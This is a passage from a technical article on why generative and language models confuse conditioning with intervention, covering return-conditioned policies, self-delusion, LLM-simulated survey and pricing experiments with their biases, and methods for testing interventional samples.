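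Suppose the agent does the right thing with probability c, whichever bear it meets. Among the visits on which it hugged, the share of teddy bears is then also c, so the model predicts a reward for hugging of

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−0.5) = 1.5c − 0.5

For an agent that is right 90% of the time, the model predicts that hugging has a value of 0.85. The true value of hugging without looking is 0.25, and the model predicts this correctly only if c = ½, when the agent's actions are unrelated to the bear. If the agent can instead stay at home for a value of 0.6, planning with the model favours the forest whenever c is above about 0.73, so training on a more skilful agent makes these plans worse.

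Rezende and colleagues correct this with a *causal partial model*, which adds a variable z between what the agent knows and what it does. For example, z can be the action the agent intended before random exploration, which sometimes replaces it with another. The action depends on the bear only through z, so backdoor adjustment over z gives the action's effect. Such a variable is usually hard to find when there are hidden confounders, but the researchers built this agent and can record any part of its decision process.

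If the intention is right 90% of the time, the agent intends to hug on half its visits. Hugging is worth 0.85 when the agent intended to hug, and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35 when it intended to run. The average value of hugging is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25, as expected. The agent has to explore, because otherwise the data would contain no hugs by an agent that meant to run.

| Plan | Ordinary model | Causal partial model | True value |
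|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the forest and hug | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Visit and follow the agent's intention | – | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Visit, look, and hug only a teddy | – | – | 0.50 |
| Stay at home | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The first column assumes that exploration is rare. The table also shows why knowing the correct value of a fixed action sequence is not enough to plan well. Setting the action to "hug" makes it independent of the bear, so the agent can't use what it would learn by looking. A better intervention replaces the agent's decision rule, P(a | bear), with a new rule that can still depend on the bear. The causal partial model can evaluate only rules that use z, so it finds the plan worth 0.425 but not the one worth 0.50. To improve further, the agent would have to collect new data with a better policy and retrain the model.

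In one experiment, the agent visited the forest half the time and acted correctly there with probability 0.9. Rezende and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each kind of model. The policy trained in the ordinary model earned less than 0.6, although the model predicted more, while the one trained in the causal model earned 0.6, as predicted. The ordinary model also led to lower scores in a simplified Pac-Man game. In a 3D maze where food appeared at random on the left or right, it overestimated the chance of finding food, while the causal model correctly generated food in about half its simulations.

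The damage was smaller with a planner based on MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. The model receives as input the situation in which the agent chooses its first action, so its estimate of that action's value is unconfounded. The planner gives this estimate some weight, so it explores the forest branch less.

### Asking for a high return

Another way to get actions from a generative model is to condition on success. The *Decision Transformer*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns from sequences of situations, actions and future rewards. To use it, we specify a high total reward, called the *return*, and sample actions conditioned on it.

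Choosing actions by conditioning on a desired return fails when success depends on luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions that each make up a third of the data. A safe action always returns 1. One gamble returns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5, and the other gamble never returns exactly 1. If we condition on a return of 1, Bayes' rule gives the safe action a probability of 1 / (1 + ½) = ⅔ and the first gamble ⅓. The average return is then ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17, however much data the model has.

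This example has no confounder, because each action appears equally often in the data regardless of anything else. P(return | action) therefore equals the interventional probability P(return | do(action)), and we could use it to pick the safe action. The problem comes from conditioning on the return, which is a collider because both the action and luck affect it. Every gamble among the cases with a return of 1 won, but a model that copies those gambles can't control whether its own will win.

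A hidden confounder makes the problem worse. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return in a game may come from facing a weak opponent. Conditioning the model on a high return then makes it act as if the opponent were known to be weak. More generally, Ortega and colleagues argue that choosing a goal is itself an action, so conditioning on the goal gives false evidence about the hidden task.

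Paster and colleagues prove which goals a model can reliably achieve in this way. Conditioning on the goal must not change the probabilities of the environment's responses to the agent's actions. The goal of winning a gamble violates this condition, but "take an action whose average return is 1" does not. Their method, ESPER, groups the recorded sequences independently of the environment's random responses, then conditions on each group's average return. The table shows the best average scores, where 1 is the maximum.

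| | Conditioning on return | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Conservative Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the value of each action.

More recent theory shows that conditioning on success still has a use. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies the case where each attempt either succeeds or fails. Let Q(a) be the success rate after action a, and V the overall success rate in the data. Conditioning on success multiplies the probability of each action by Q(a)/V. For a single decision, the new success rate is therefore

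V + Var(Q) / V

which is never below V. Russo proves that sequences of decisions cannot do worse either, provided that the model sees everything on which the recorded actions depended. The improvement may be tiny. With two equally common actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the success rate rises from 50% to only 50.005%.

This is consistent with the gambling example. If success means a return of exactly 1, conditioning raises the success rate from ½ to ⅚, but the average return is poor because exact success was the wrong target. Russo finds a similar effect when success means exceeding a threshold. Moderately high thresholds can speed up improvement, but very high ones favour actions with volatile results over actions that are good on average.

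The theorem does not cover the prize-or-frog problem, because the expert's actions depend on θ, which the model does not observe. Since the expert always succeeds, conditioning on the prize changes nothing, and the model still finds the prize only half the time.

An action can be misleading evidence about what the same agent will do later, even without luck or hidden facts. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first move wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among random players, one in eight wins with three diamonds and one in four wins after starting with a heart. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. If it started with a diamond, it would choose two more and always win, but the probabilities for its first move come from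 random players, who usually don't follow a first diamond with two more.

If we retrain the model on its own wins, the odds of starting with a diamond double each round, from 1:2 to 1:1 to 2:1 and so on. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this retraining converges to an optimal policy in finite games with a win-or-lose result, if the initial policy gives every action a nonzero probability. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised a small model's average score as first player from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a draw as half a win.

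### When the problem disappears

Self-delusion occurs only if the recorded actions depend on something that is missing from the model's input and also affects what happens next. If the model is given θ before it chooses a box, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. Strong evidence about θ has nearly the same effect. Suppose the model's input includes a label that names the right box 95% of the time. The model opens the labelled box 95% of the time and finds the prize in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases. It still predicts the prize with certainty, but its average error is 9.5 percentage points instead of 50.

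Ortega and colleagues expect many practical tasks to be like this, because a detailed observation often reveals what the task is. Long, informative messages from a user could also reveal the task to a language model. A world model without observations is also safe in a deterministic environment, where the starting situation and the actions determine everything else. Rezende and colleagues add that such a model gives correct results if the simulated policy is the one that produced the data.

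Luck also has no effect on success conditioning when the environment is deterministic. Russo notes that text generation is deterministic in this way, because choosing a word just adds it to the text. Training a language model on its correct solutions to mathematical problems therefore avoids the gambling problem. An agent that searches the web or negotiates with people gets less predictable responses, so luck can matter again.

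### Tests on language models

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how a language model's earlier answers affect its later ones. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers changed the model's previous answers so that a chosen proportion were wrong, then measured whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100.

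Accuracy fell as the proportion of wrong answers in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history, but they too did worse after an incorrect one. The score counted an update as correct even if it started from a wrong total, so inherited errors do not explain the decline. Sinha and colleagues attribute it to the models continuing the text in the most likely way, since a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

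This resembles the card game, in which earlier moves are evidence about what kind of player made them. In ordinary text, past mistakes suggest a careless writer, but mistakes that researchers inserted are not evidence about the model's ability to add. However, the task has no hidden fact like the location of the prize, so the experiment does not test the full prize-or-frog problem. The models may simply have copied a pattern.

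Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models that did not reason first, removing the history helped, but asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. The difficulty of each step may also matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) finds that a counter increasing by only 1 each turn stays accurate where the running total fails.

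A different kind of test comes closer to showing self-delusion. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) gave language models advice after they had answered a question, then asked for a final answer with or without their first one in view. The models were more confident in their first answer when they could see it, and stuck to it even against contrary evidence. A model's own guess gives it no new information about the question, so seeing the guess again should not make it more confident.

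## Do experiments simulated with language models show the effects of interventions?

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models in place of people in experiments. They describe a person in a prompt, add one of several treatments, such as a price or a message, and take the difference between the answers as the treatment's effect. The model may use the treatment as evidence about the person and the situation, even though the researcher chooses the treatment, as in a randomised trial. The word "treated" was evidence of severe illness in the case notes in the same way. Simulated effects often rank real treatments well, but their sizes are unreliable, and some have the wrong sign.

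### Prices in a simulated shop

Gui and Toubia tested this with grocery prices in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2025, first version 2023). They priced each of 40 products, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola, at 11 levels from zero to twice the regular price. At each price, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, 50 times whether a shopper would buy the product. They also surveyed about 1,000 Americans, who each saw one randomly chosen price per product.

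As the price rose, the people bought less, but the simulated shoppers bought more at first and then less. The simulated shoppers did this even when the researchers left out the price of zero, which is rare in real shops.

The researchers found a possible reason with another set of prompts, which stated the product's price and had the model fill in other facts about the situation. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing brand. In an experiment where the price was set at random, neither of these could depend on it. In ordinary shops, these prices tend to rise and fall together, because an expensive neighbourhood or a rise in costs affects many prices at once. The model's guesses are therefore reasonable as conditional samples.

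Such guesses can hide or reverse the effect of a price. Suppose that adding a dollar to a product's price lowers the chance of a purchase by 5 percentage points, and adding a dollar to the competitor's price raises it by 4. If the guessed competitor's price rises by 80 cents for every dollar added to the product's price, the simulated effect is −5 + 0.8 × 4 = −1.8 points. If it rises by $1.50, the effect is +1 point, and demand appears to grow with the price.

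The evidence that this caused the odd demand curve is indirect, because the questions about other prices and about buying were in separate prompts. The model might also have treated very low prices as a sign of poor quality, which would be a mistake about how shoppers respond to prices rather than confounding.

### Adding details to the prompt

The usual remedy for confounding is to hold the shared causes fixed, which with a language model means writing them into the prompt. Gui and Toubia had the model generate 500 shoppers for each product with the price left blank, then showed each shopper every price. This resembles drawing the confounders u from P(u) instead of P(u | x), where x is the price. The demand curve became more realistic, but some confounding remained.

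For Coca-Cola, an extra sentence in the prompt also fixed the competitor's price at $8.26, Coca-Cola's own regular price. The simulated shoppers then bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't notice the competitor's price or don't care about it. Stating that price stopped the model from inferring it but also gave it too much weight in the decision, an error psychologists call focalism. In the gap formula, the extra sentence corrected P(u | x) but distorted P(y | x, u). Studies of people can avoid this trade-off because researchers can adjust for a characteristic after the participants have made their choices.

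Gui and Toubia also compared the model's answers with those of a panel of real people who had answered the same pricing questions. They described these people to the model in increasing detail and measured the average absolute difference between simulated and real purchase probabilities.

| Details in the prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic and social facts | 0.225 |
| Plus how readily the person spends money | 0.097 |
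| Plus two measures of impatience | 0.099 |
| Plus risk aversion | 0.141 |
| 25 details in all | 0.203 |
| 30 details in all | 0.193 |

All the improvement came from a single detail, and most of it had disappeared by the time Gui and Toubia added the last one. They suggest focalism as the reason. They always added the details in the same order, so the results can't separate the effect of adding more details from the effects of particular ones. The spending score may also have helped only by making the simulated people buy about as often as the real ones, without improving their response to prices.

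### One prompt, two questions

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguous prompts. Suppose we tell a model that a product costs $5 and ask whether the customer buys it. The question could be about customers who happen to find the product at $5, in which case the answer is P(y | x), or about what customers would do if someone set the price to $5, in which case the answer is P(y | do(x)). Any model, however capable, has only one distribution of answers for each prompt, so if the two correct answers differ, it must get at least one of them wrong.

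The proof doesn't establish whether a model will interpret a prompt as observational or experimental. A model that always chose the experimental interpretation would be right whenever the user was running an experiment. Gui and Toubia expect models to lean towards the observational interpretation because most training data are observational, but that is an empirical claim and not part of the proof.

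More detail can make a prompt more ambiguous. In one of the paper's examples, a customer reads an article about sugar and health, then sees Coca-Cola at $4.99 with its sugar content displayed. The experimenter may have set the price, the article or the sugar information, and the prompt would be the same for each of these interventions.

The obvious solution is to state in the prompt what the experimenter randomised. This statement works like the label "randomised" in the trial records discussed earlier. In their "blinded" prompt, Gui and Toubia told the model only that it was a customer. In their "unblinded" prompt, they told it that it was an expert in predicting customer behaviour, that the price in a survey had been drawn at random from a stated range, and that each customer saw one price and did not know about the randomisation.

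Unblinding reduced GPT-4o-mini's average error from 0.532 to 0.397. The initial error was very poor, since answering 50% for every product and price would give an average error of at most 0.5. Across OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 (2025), unblinding reduced the error by between 1% and over 60%.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of mentioning randomisation, because the unblinded prompt also changed the model's role from customer to expert and stated a price range whose midpoint was the product's regular price. Either change alone could have improved the predictions.

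Gui and Toubia then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the survey answers, each time leaving out one of four groups of products and testing the model on that group. In a second version, they added 10,000 records from Amazon. These records contain only purchases, so they include no cases of customers turning down a product because of its price.

| Prompts in training | Prompts in testing | Error, survey data | Error, survey and Amazon data |
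|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | Blinded | 0.134 | 0.233 |
| Blinded | Unblinded | 0.128 | 0.126 |
| Unblinded | Blinded | 0.130 | 0.145 |
| Unblinded | Unblinded | 0.113 | 0.120 |

With survey data alone, training on people's answers cut the error from 0.532 to 0.134, and unblinding in both training and testing reduced it further to 0.113. Unblinding mattered much more with the mixed data, where it cut the error from 0.233 to 0.120. The blinded survey prompts looked much like the Amazon prompts, so the model had little information about which records were relevant.

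Unblinding only the test prompts worked nearly as well, with an error of 0.126, although the model had never seen such a prompt during fine-tuning. It may have used the information about randomisation, or it may just have stopped imitating the Amazon records because the prompt no longer resembled them. Testing a prompt with an equally distinctive label that did not mention randomisation would help distinguish these explanations.

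### When the treatment changes the simulated person

A treatment can also change what the model infers about the participant. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun et al., 2026) gives the example of two AI health coaches that each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and the model writes the man's replies as those of a serious athlete. The other speaks more generally, and the model writes the man as less active. If the second man is more satisfied, we can't tell whether he had a better coach or is easier to please. The paper calls this change in the simulated user *user drift*.

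In a simulated experiment, the gap formula applies among people who share a description. Let L be the traits stated in the prompt, U the person's other traits and X the treatment. A real trial averages outcomes over P(u | l), because people have all their traits before the treatment. The model receives L and X first and infers U from both, so it averages over P(u | x, l).

Giving both simulated participants the same description therefore makes them identical only in the traits it mentions.

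Lin and colleagues also derive how far drift distorts an effect. Let μ(a, b) be the average outcome under treatment a for the kind of people who appear under treatment b. The simulated effect is μ(1, 1) − μ(0, 0). If both treatments are equally common, the true effect is

[μ(1, 1) − μ(0, 0)] − ½ [μ(1, 1) − μ(1, 0) + μ(0, 1) − μ(0, 0)]

The second bracket compares different people under the same treatment. In the illness example, half of this bracket is −0.30, the same bias as before.

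To detect drift, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated people about *negative control outcomes*, which are things the treatment should not affect, such as race or citizenship. They then measured the total variation distance (TVD) between the answers under the two treatments. They ran three experiments:

- **Survey:** People read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then said how high a priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration.
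- **Books:** People talked with a chatbot that described a book in a positive or negative way, then said how likely they were to read it.
- **Films:** The same, with a film in place of the book.

At first, the prompts stated only age and sex. The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Qwen3-30B, all released in 2025 or 2026. Most models simulated 100 people, with 30 trials per person under each treatment. Gemini 3 Flash simulated only 10 people, with five trials each.

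The answers to the control questions differed substantially between treatments in most cases. Lin and colleagues suspect that models that are better at inferring missing context drift more, but the evidence is mixed. In the film experiment, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 4B, which they expected to be the weakest at this, hardly drifted. In the survey, however, Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, drifted most.

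### Correcting drift by adding traits

Lin and colleagues tried to reduce drift in rounds:

1. After each treatment, ask the simulated person about further traits.
2. Pool the answers from both treatments and pick one set at random.
3. Add these traits to the person's description, and start again with both treatments.

They began with region, income, education, marital status and religion, then added answers to 20 questions chosen for the topic, such as how often the person worries about crime.

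In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status to the descriptions increased the TVD for several models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The TVD fell once the descriptions also included religion, and fell further with the targeted questions. In the book and film experiments, the TVD fell for many models but barely changed for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated treatment effects changed mostly in the early rounds and then settled. Generic demographic details, the usual way to describe simulated participants, can therefore increase the TVD, while details related to the treatment and outcome often reduce it.

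Part of the fall in TVD may be an artefact of the answers becoming more predictable. Even without drift, two small sets of answers differ by chance. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, the expected TVD is about 0.10 between two sets of 30 and about 0.25 between two sets of five. If a more detailed description makes 95% of the answers the same under both treatments, the expected TVD between sets of 30 falls to about 0.04.

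The pooling in step 2 makes the two groups alike, but it can change the population. Lin and colleagues argue that equal pooling matches a trial that assigns the treatments with equal probability. But people in a trial have their traits before they are assigned a treatment, so the assignment probabilities do not affect the mix of people. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, 10% of all patients get the treatment, and 90% of those treated are severely ill. Then about 46% of the untreated are severely ill, and pooling the two groups equally gives a population in which 68% are severely ill instead of 50%. It would be safer to ask about traits before the prompt mentions any treatment, as Gui and Toubia did by leaving the price blank. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the population may change, and found that the overall mix of some traits shifted between rounds for Gemma 4 31B.

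### A changed persona or a changed report?

Treatments can change what real people say about themselves, so a different answer to a control question does not prove that the model is simulating a different person. Five of the survey's control questions ask about other political priorities, including terrorism. A statement about national security might well lead real people to prioritize terrorism more, so a change in this answer could be an effect of the treatment.

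Race and citizenship avoid this problem but may not reveal drift in other traits. In the book experiment, some models' demographic answers hardly differed between treatments, even though the estimated effect kept changing from round to round.

The model may also report a trait badly without changing how it simulates the person. After the conversation about books, Lin and colleagues asked the models to repeat the traits in the original description. Gemma 4 31B did this most reliably, and Gemma 3 4B was by far the worst. In some experiments, GPT-OSS-20B often refused to answer control questions. The TVD would rise if one treatment led to more refusals, even if the simulated person stayed the same, but it would stay low and could hide real drift if nearly all the answers were refusals.

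A drifting trait matters for an estimated effect only if it influences the outcome. Lin and colleagues asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so their data cannot show whether the simulated people who changed party were also the ones who changed their view on immigration. Asking both questions in the same conversation would show this, but the first answer could then influence the second. Adding traits changed the estimated effects, which supports the idea that the drift matters, but extra text can also change how the model simulates a decision, as stating the competitor's price did.

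### Every edit also changes the wording

Researchers also use simulated experiments to study the models themselves. To test for bias in medical advice, for example, they change a patient's gender in the prompt and count how often the answer changes. This is an intervention on the model's input, so the experiment doesn't need to match a human population. But Yang, Levy and colleagues point out in *Compared to What?* (2026) that the edit also changes the wording, and models are sensitive to wording.

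The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender.

Yang and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens. Matching the share matters because heavier paraphrasing changes more answers. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens altered 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% altered 14%.

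They applied this baseline to an earlier study, which had found that gender and writing style affected medical advice from two Llama 3.1 models. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all of them for expressive language in the smaller model. Comparing the edits with the random variation between repeated runs would have been too lenient. By that standard, 14 of 24 effects stood out, but 12 of those were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

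The method can still detect real effects. In one test, Qwen3-32B classified the subjects of short biographies as professors or nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%. This rarely changed the answer, because the model usually gave one profession a much higher probability than the other.

Counting changed answers can miss such effects because it ignores the direction of the changes. Suppose a paraphrase changes 7 answers in 100 from "yes" to "no" and another 7 from "no" to "yes", while swapping the gender changes 14 from "yes" to "no". Both edits change 14 answers, but only the gender swap makes "yes" less common. Yang and colleagues use a separate regression to test for direction. They also warn that a non-significant result does not prove there is no effect, because some paraphrases change the meaning and their medical datasets are small.

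This objection applies less to Gui and Toubia's demand curves, because changing a price alters only a few characters in the prompt and the curves average over 40 products. But their comparison of blinded and unblinded prompts needs a baseline, such as an equally long instruction that doesn't mention the randomisation.

### Comparisons with human experiments

A model's answers may depend on the right attribute but change with it differently from people's answers. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) compared simulations with 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The study used GPT-4 to simulate the participants' responses and calculated the effects from the differences in simulated responses between treatments.

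The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for experiments whose results were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain it. Correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects.

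The type of treatment may explain why these simulations did better than the ones with prices. Prices in shops are correlated with many other facts, whereas researchers usually write a survey message for the experiment itself. Such a message has not previously reached particular kinds of people, so the model can infer less from it. Still, the border-security statements show that even a short message can cause drift.

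Correlation also does not measure whether the simulated effects are the right size. If a simulation doubled every effect, its correlation with the real effects would still be perfect. In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4's estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Drift could contribute to this, for example if a statement in favour of border security also made the simulated reader more conservative. Comparing simulated and real effects cannot show how much of the error comes from drift and how much from wrong predictions of how a given person responds. The two errors can also cancel, so a correct effect does not prove that the simulated people stayed the same.

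In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed the 70 experiments and compared GPT-4 with a rule that always predicts no effect. GPT-4's mean squared error was only 10% lower than the rule's, but it was 66% lower when they rescaled GPT-4's predictions by a factor estimated from the other experiments. The simulations were therefore very informative about which effects were larger, but setting their scale required human results.

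The same rule exposes a weakness in a common test of simulations, which checks whether the simulated and human effects agree within a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed on 58 of 156 comparisons, while predicting zero every time passed on 72. But GPT-4 also passed on 16 comparisons where predicting zero failed, compared with the 1.6 expected if its predictions had been only noise around zero. So GPT-4 did respond to the treatments, which the number of passes alone would not have shown.

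Shao and colleagues also tested a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two experiments about climate change. The larger one had 4,003 American participants, some of whom were told that 79% of the public thinks people should try to fight global warming. Shao and colleagues gave the model each participant's answers from before the treatment, then ran it both with and without the message. The message shifted beliefs about social norms by 0.351 standard deviations among the real participants, but by only 0.065 among the simulated ones. All five models that answered these questions underestimated the effect. Halving every simulated effect, as GPT-4's results might suggest, would have made this error worse.

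The simulated effect on people's intentions to speak up about the climate was 0.028 standard deviations, close to the human effect of 0.007. However, the human effect was so small that a prediction of zero would also have passed the test.

A simulated outcome can also start so close to its maximum that an intervention has too little room to increase it. Shao and colleagues used language models to recreate an experiment in which groups of five discussed a problem with or without an AI facilitator. In the human groups, the facilitator increased the number of facts mentioned by 2.9. Groups simulated with Claude Sonnet 5.5 already mentioned 27.2 of the 30 facts without the facilitator, so it could add at most 2.8, and it added 1.0. In groups simulated with a Mistral model, the facilitator reduced the number by 1.8.

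### Realistic answers and wrong effects

When researchers have no human experiment to compare with, they often check whether the simulated answers look realistic. Li and Ji (2026) tested this check in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries and 11 treatments meant to change climate attitudes and behaviour. The models they used, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or older ones.

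| Average error, on a 100-point scale | Language models | Regression methods |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3–26.1 | 23.0–23.7 |
| Treatment effects | 8.7–9.4 | 4.3–4.4 |

The models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard regression methods but made about twice the error on treatment effects. A simulation can predict answers well and effects badly because an effect is the difference between answers with and without treatment. If a simulation puts everyone's answers 20 points too high both with and without treatment, the effect is correct. If it puts them 5 points too high with treatment and 5 too low without, the answers are more accurate but the effect is 10 points too high.

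The prompt that gave the most realistic answers, which included examples from similar respondents, increased the error in the estimated treatment effect for 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of climate-friendly actions, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

Actions were harder to simulate than attitudes. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking climate-friendly action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 in answers simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The model may have generated answers as if people who change their minds also change their behaviour.

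Failures like these have led some researchers to propose using simulations only to rank treatments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that such rankings are coarser than they look, and that only comparisons with human data can show how much coarser. Rankings for particular groups of people may be even less reliable. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), large replication projects found that GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments, but only 46–63% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. GPT-4 also produced significant effects where the original studies had found none. A researcher with 20 possible messages could still use a simulation to choose five for a trial with people, then use the trial to measure the size of their effects.

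## How can one test whether a model produces interventional samples?

Testing whether a model produces interventional samples requires more than additional records like those it was trained on, because good conditional samples match those records too. The extra information could come from a simulated world with a known answer, knowledge of what causes X, records in which X was assigned by a different mechanism, or a real experiment. Outside testers who cannot retrain the model may have only its outputs and some assumptions about what causes what.

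### Why observational data are not enough

Eslami (2026), in *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification*, gives an example with two normally distributed variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, whose correlation is ρ. In one world X causes Y, and in the other Y causes X. The recorded pairs have the same distribution in both worlds, but setting X to a gives different results:

| World | Distribution of Y under do(X = a) | With ρ = 0.6 and a = 2 |
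|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Normal, mean ρa, variance 1 − ρ² | Mean 1.2, variance 0.64 |
| Y causes X | Normal, mean 0, variance 1 | Mean 0, variance 1 |

A model that conditions on X = 2 produces samples with mean 1.2 and variance 0.64 in both worlds, but these samples match the interventional distribution only in the first. Comparing samples with recorded data cannot distinguish the two cases, as we would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem.

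Eslami also proves that comparing a model with the real system under a set of interventions rules out every candidate model that differs detectably from the system under at least one of them. The remaining candidates may still differ from one another under interventions outside the set, so passing the test supports a model only for the interventions tested.

The test result also depends on the value chosen for X and the measure used to compare samples. If we set X to 0 in the example, Y has mean 0 in both worlds, so a test that compares only averages would find no difference. More extreme values of a move the means further apart, but Eslami warns that a value far outside the training data can make a model fail for reasons unrelated to causal direction.

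### Simulated worlds with a known answer

Researchers rarely know the true interventional distribution for a real dataset, as *Frugal, Flexible, Faithful* (2025) notes, so they often simulate one. They write down an SCM, generate observational records from it and train the model on those records alone. Then they set X in the SCM, run it many times and compare the results with the model's samples.

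At least one simulated world should have a treatment that is correlated with the outcome but has no effect on it. Suppose the treatment in the illness example does nothing, so that 80% of mild cases and 30% of severe cases recover with or without it. Doctors still treat mostly severe cases, so conditional samples show recovery rates of 40% with treatment and 70% without. Correct interventional samples show 55% for both, so any difference beyond chance between a model's interventional recovery rates with and without treatment is an error.

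A model that ignores the treatment would pass this test, so we also need to test it in a world where the treatment has an effect, such as the original example.

Measuring the samples' distance from both distributions helps identify the problem. If 52% of a model's treated patients recover in the original example, the samples have a TVD of 0.02 from the conditional distribution (50%) and 0.13 from the interventional one (65%), which suggests confounding. If 30% recover, the samples are far from both distributions, and something else is wrong.

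For images or many variables at once, a kernel distance such as the MMD can replace TVD. *Causality-Encoded Diffusion Models for Interventional Sampling and Edge Inference* uses it in a simulation of the 11-protein network. The test sets four proteins and compares the generated values of the other seven with 5,000 true interventional samples. A standard diffusion model did especially badly, which the paper attributes to a large gap between the conditional and interventional distributions. The comparison does not require pairing each generated sample with a real one. For example, *Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) compares average predictions with averages over independent runs of the environment under the same command.

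Thumm, Anthony and Chen (2026), in *DoTime*, provide a ready-made set of simulated worlds for time series. One part of it covers eight causal structures, with about 1,350 simulated episodes each:

| Structure | Main feature | Do the records determine the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-variate | Treatment affects outcome, no confounding | Yes |
| Observed confounder | Recorded confounder, no effect | Yes, it is zero |
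| Back-door | Recorded confounder and a real effect | Yes |
| Confounder-mediator | Recorded confounder, and a variable through which the treatment acts | Yes |
| Mediator | Recorded variable through which the treatment acts | Yes |
| Front-door | The same, with a hidden confounder | Yes |
| Instrumental variable | Hidden confounder and a recorded instrument | Only with further assumptions |
| Unobserved confounder | Hidden confounder and nothing to correct for it | No |

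Their main score is direction accuracy, the share of predictions with the right sign. They define a model's gap as its direction accuracy in an interventional condition minus its accuracy in an observational one. For their own network, a relative of Do-PFN, they compared two versions of the same size, one trained on interventions and the other only on observations. They also tested TabPFN and Chronos-2, two existing networks without interventional training. In the interventional condition, these networks receive the value of the intervention at test time.

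| Model | Interventional | Observational | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.01 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.62 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| Thumm and colleagues' network | 0.64 | 0.55 | +0.08 |

(The gaps were calculated before rounding.) Training on interventions helped, but giving the observational models the intervention value did not. TabPFN still had the highest absolute accuracy. On the full set of episodes, a rule that always predicts the outcome's earlier average scored 0.67, slightly more than the 0.66 of the network trained on interventions. The gap therefore measures how much a network gained from interventional training rather than how well it predicts.

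The score appears to measure whether a network predicts the sign of the outcome, although Thumm and colleagues describe it as the sign of the effect. It leaves out episodes in which the outcome is close to zero, and networks trained on the structure with no effect scored 0.92 and 0.89, even though a zero effect has no sign to predict. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that getting a sign right is a weak test, since a hidden confounder can distort an effect's size without reversing its sign. In a world with no effect, we can learn more by checking whether the samples change when x changes.

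If a method fails in a simulated world that satisfies all its assumptions, there is little reason to trust it on real data. The failure could come from too little training data, but then the error should shrink with more data, whereas error caused by confounding would remain. Passing shows only that the method works in worlds like the simulated ones. In the *DoTime* tests, the advantage of interventional training disappeared on two sets of worlds whose dynamics were not included in training, with gaps of −0.01 and +0.02.

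### The invariance test

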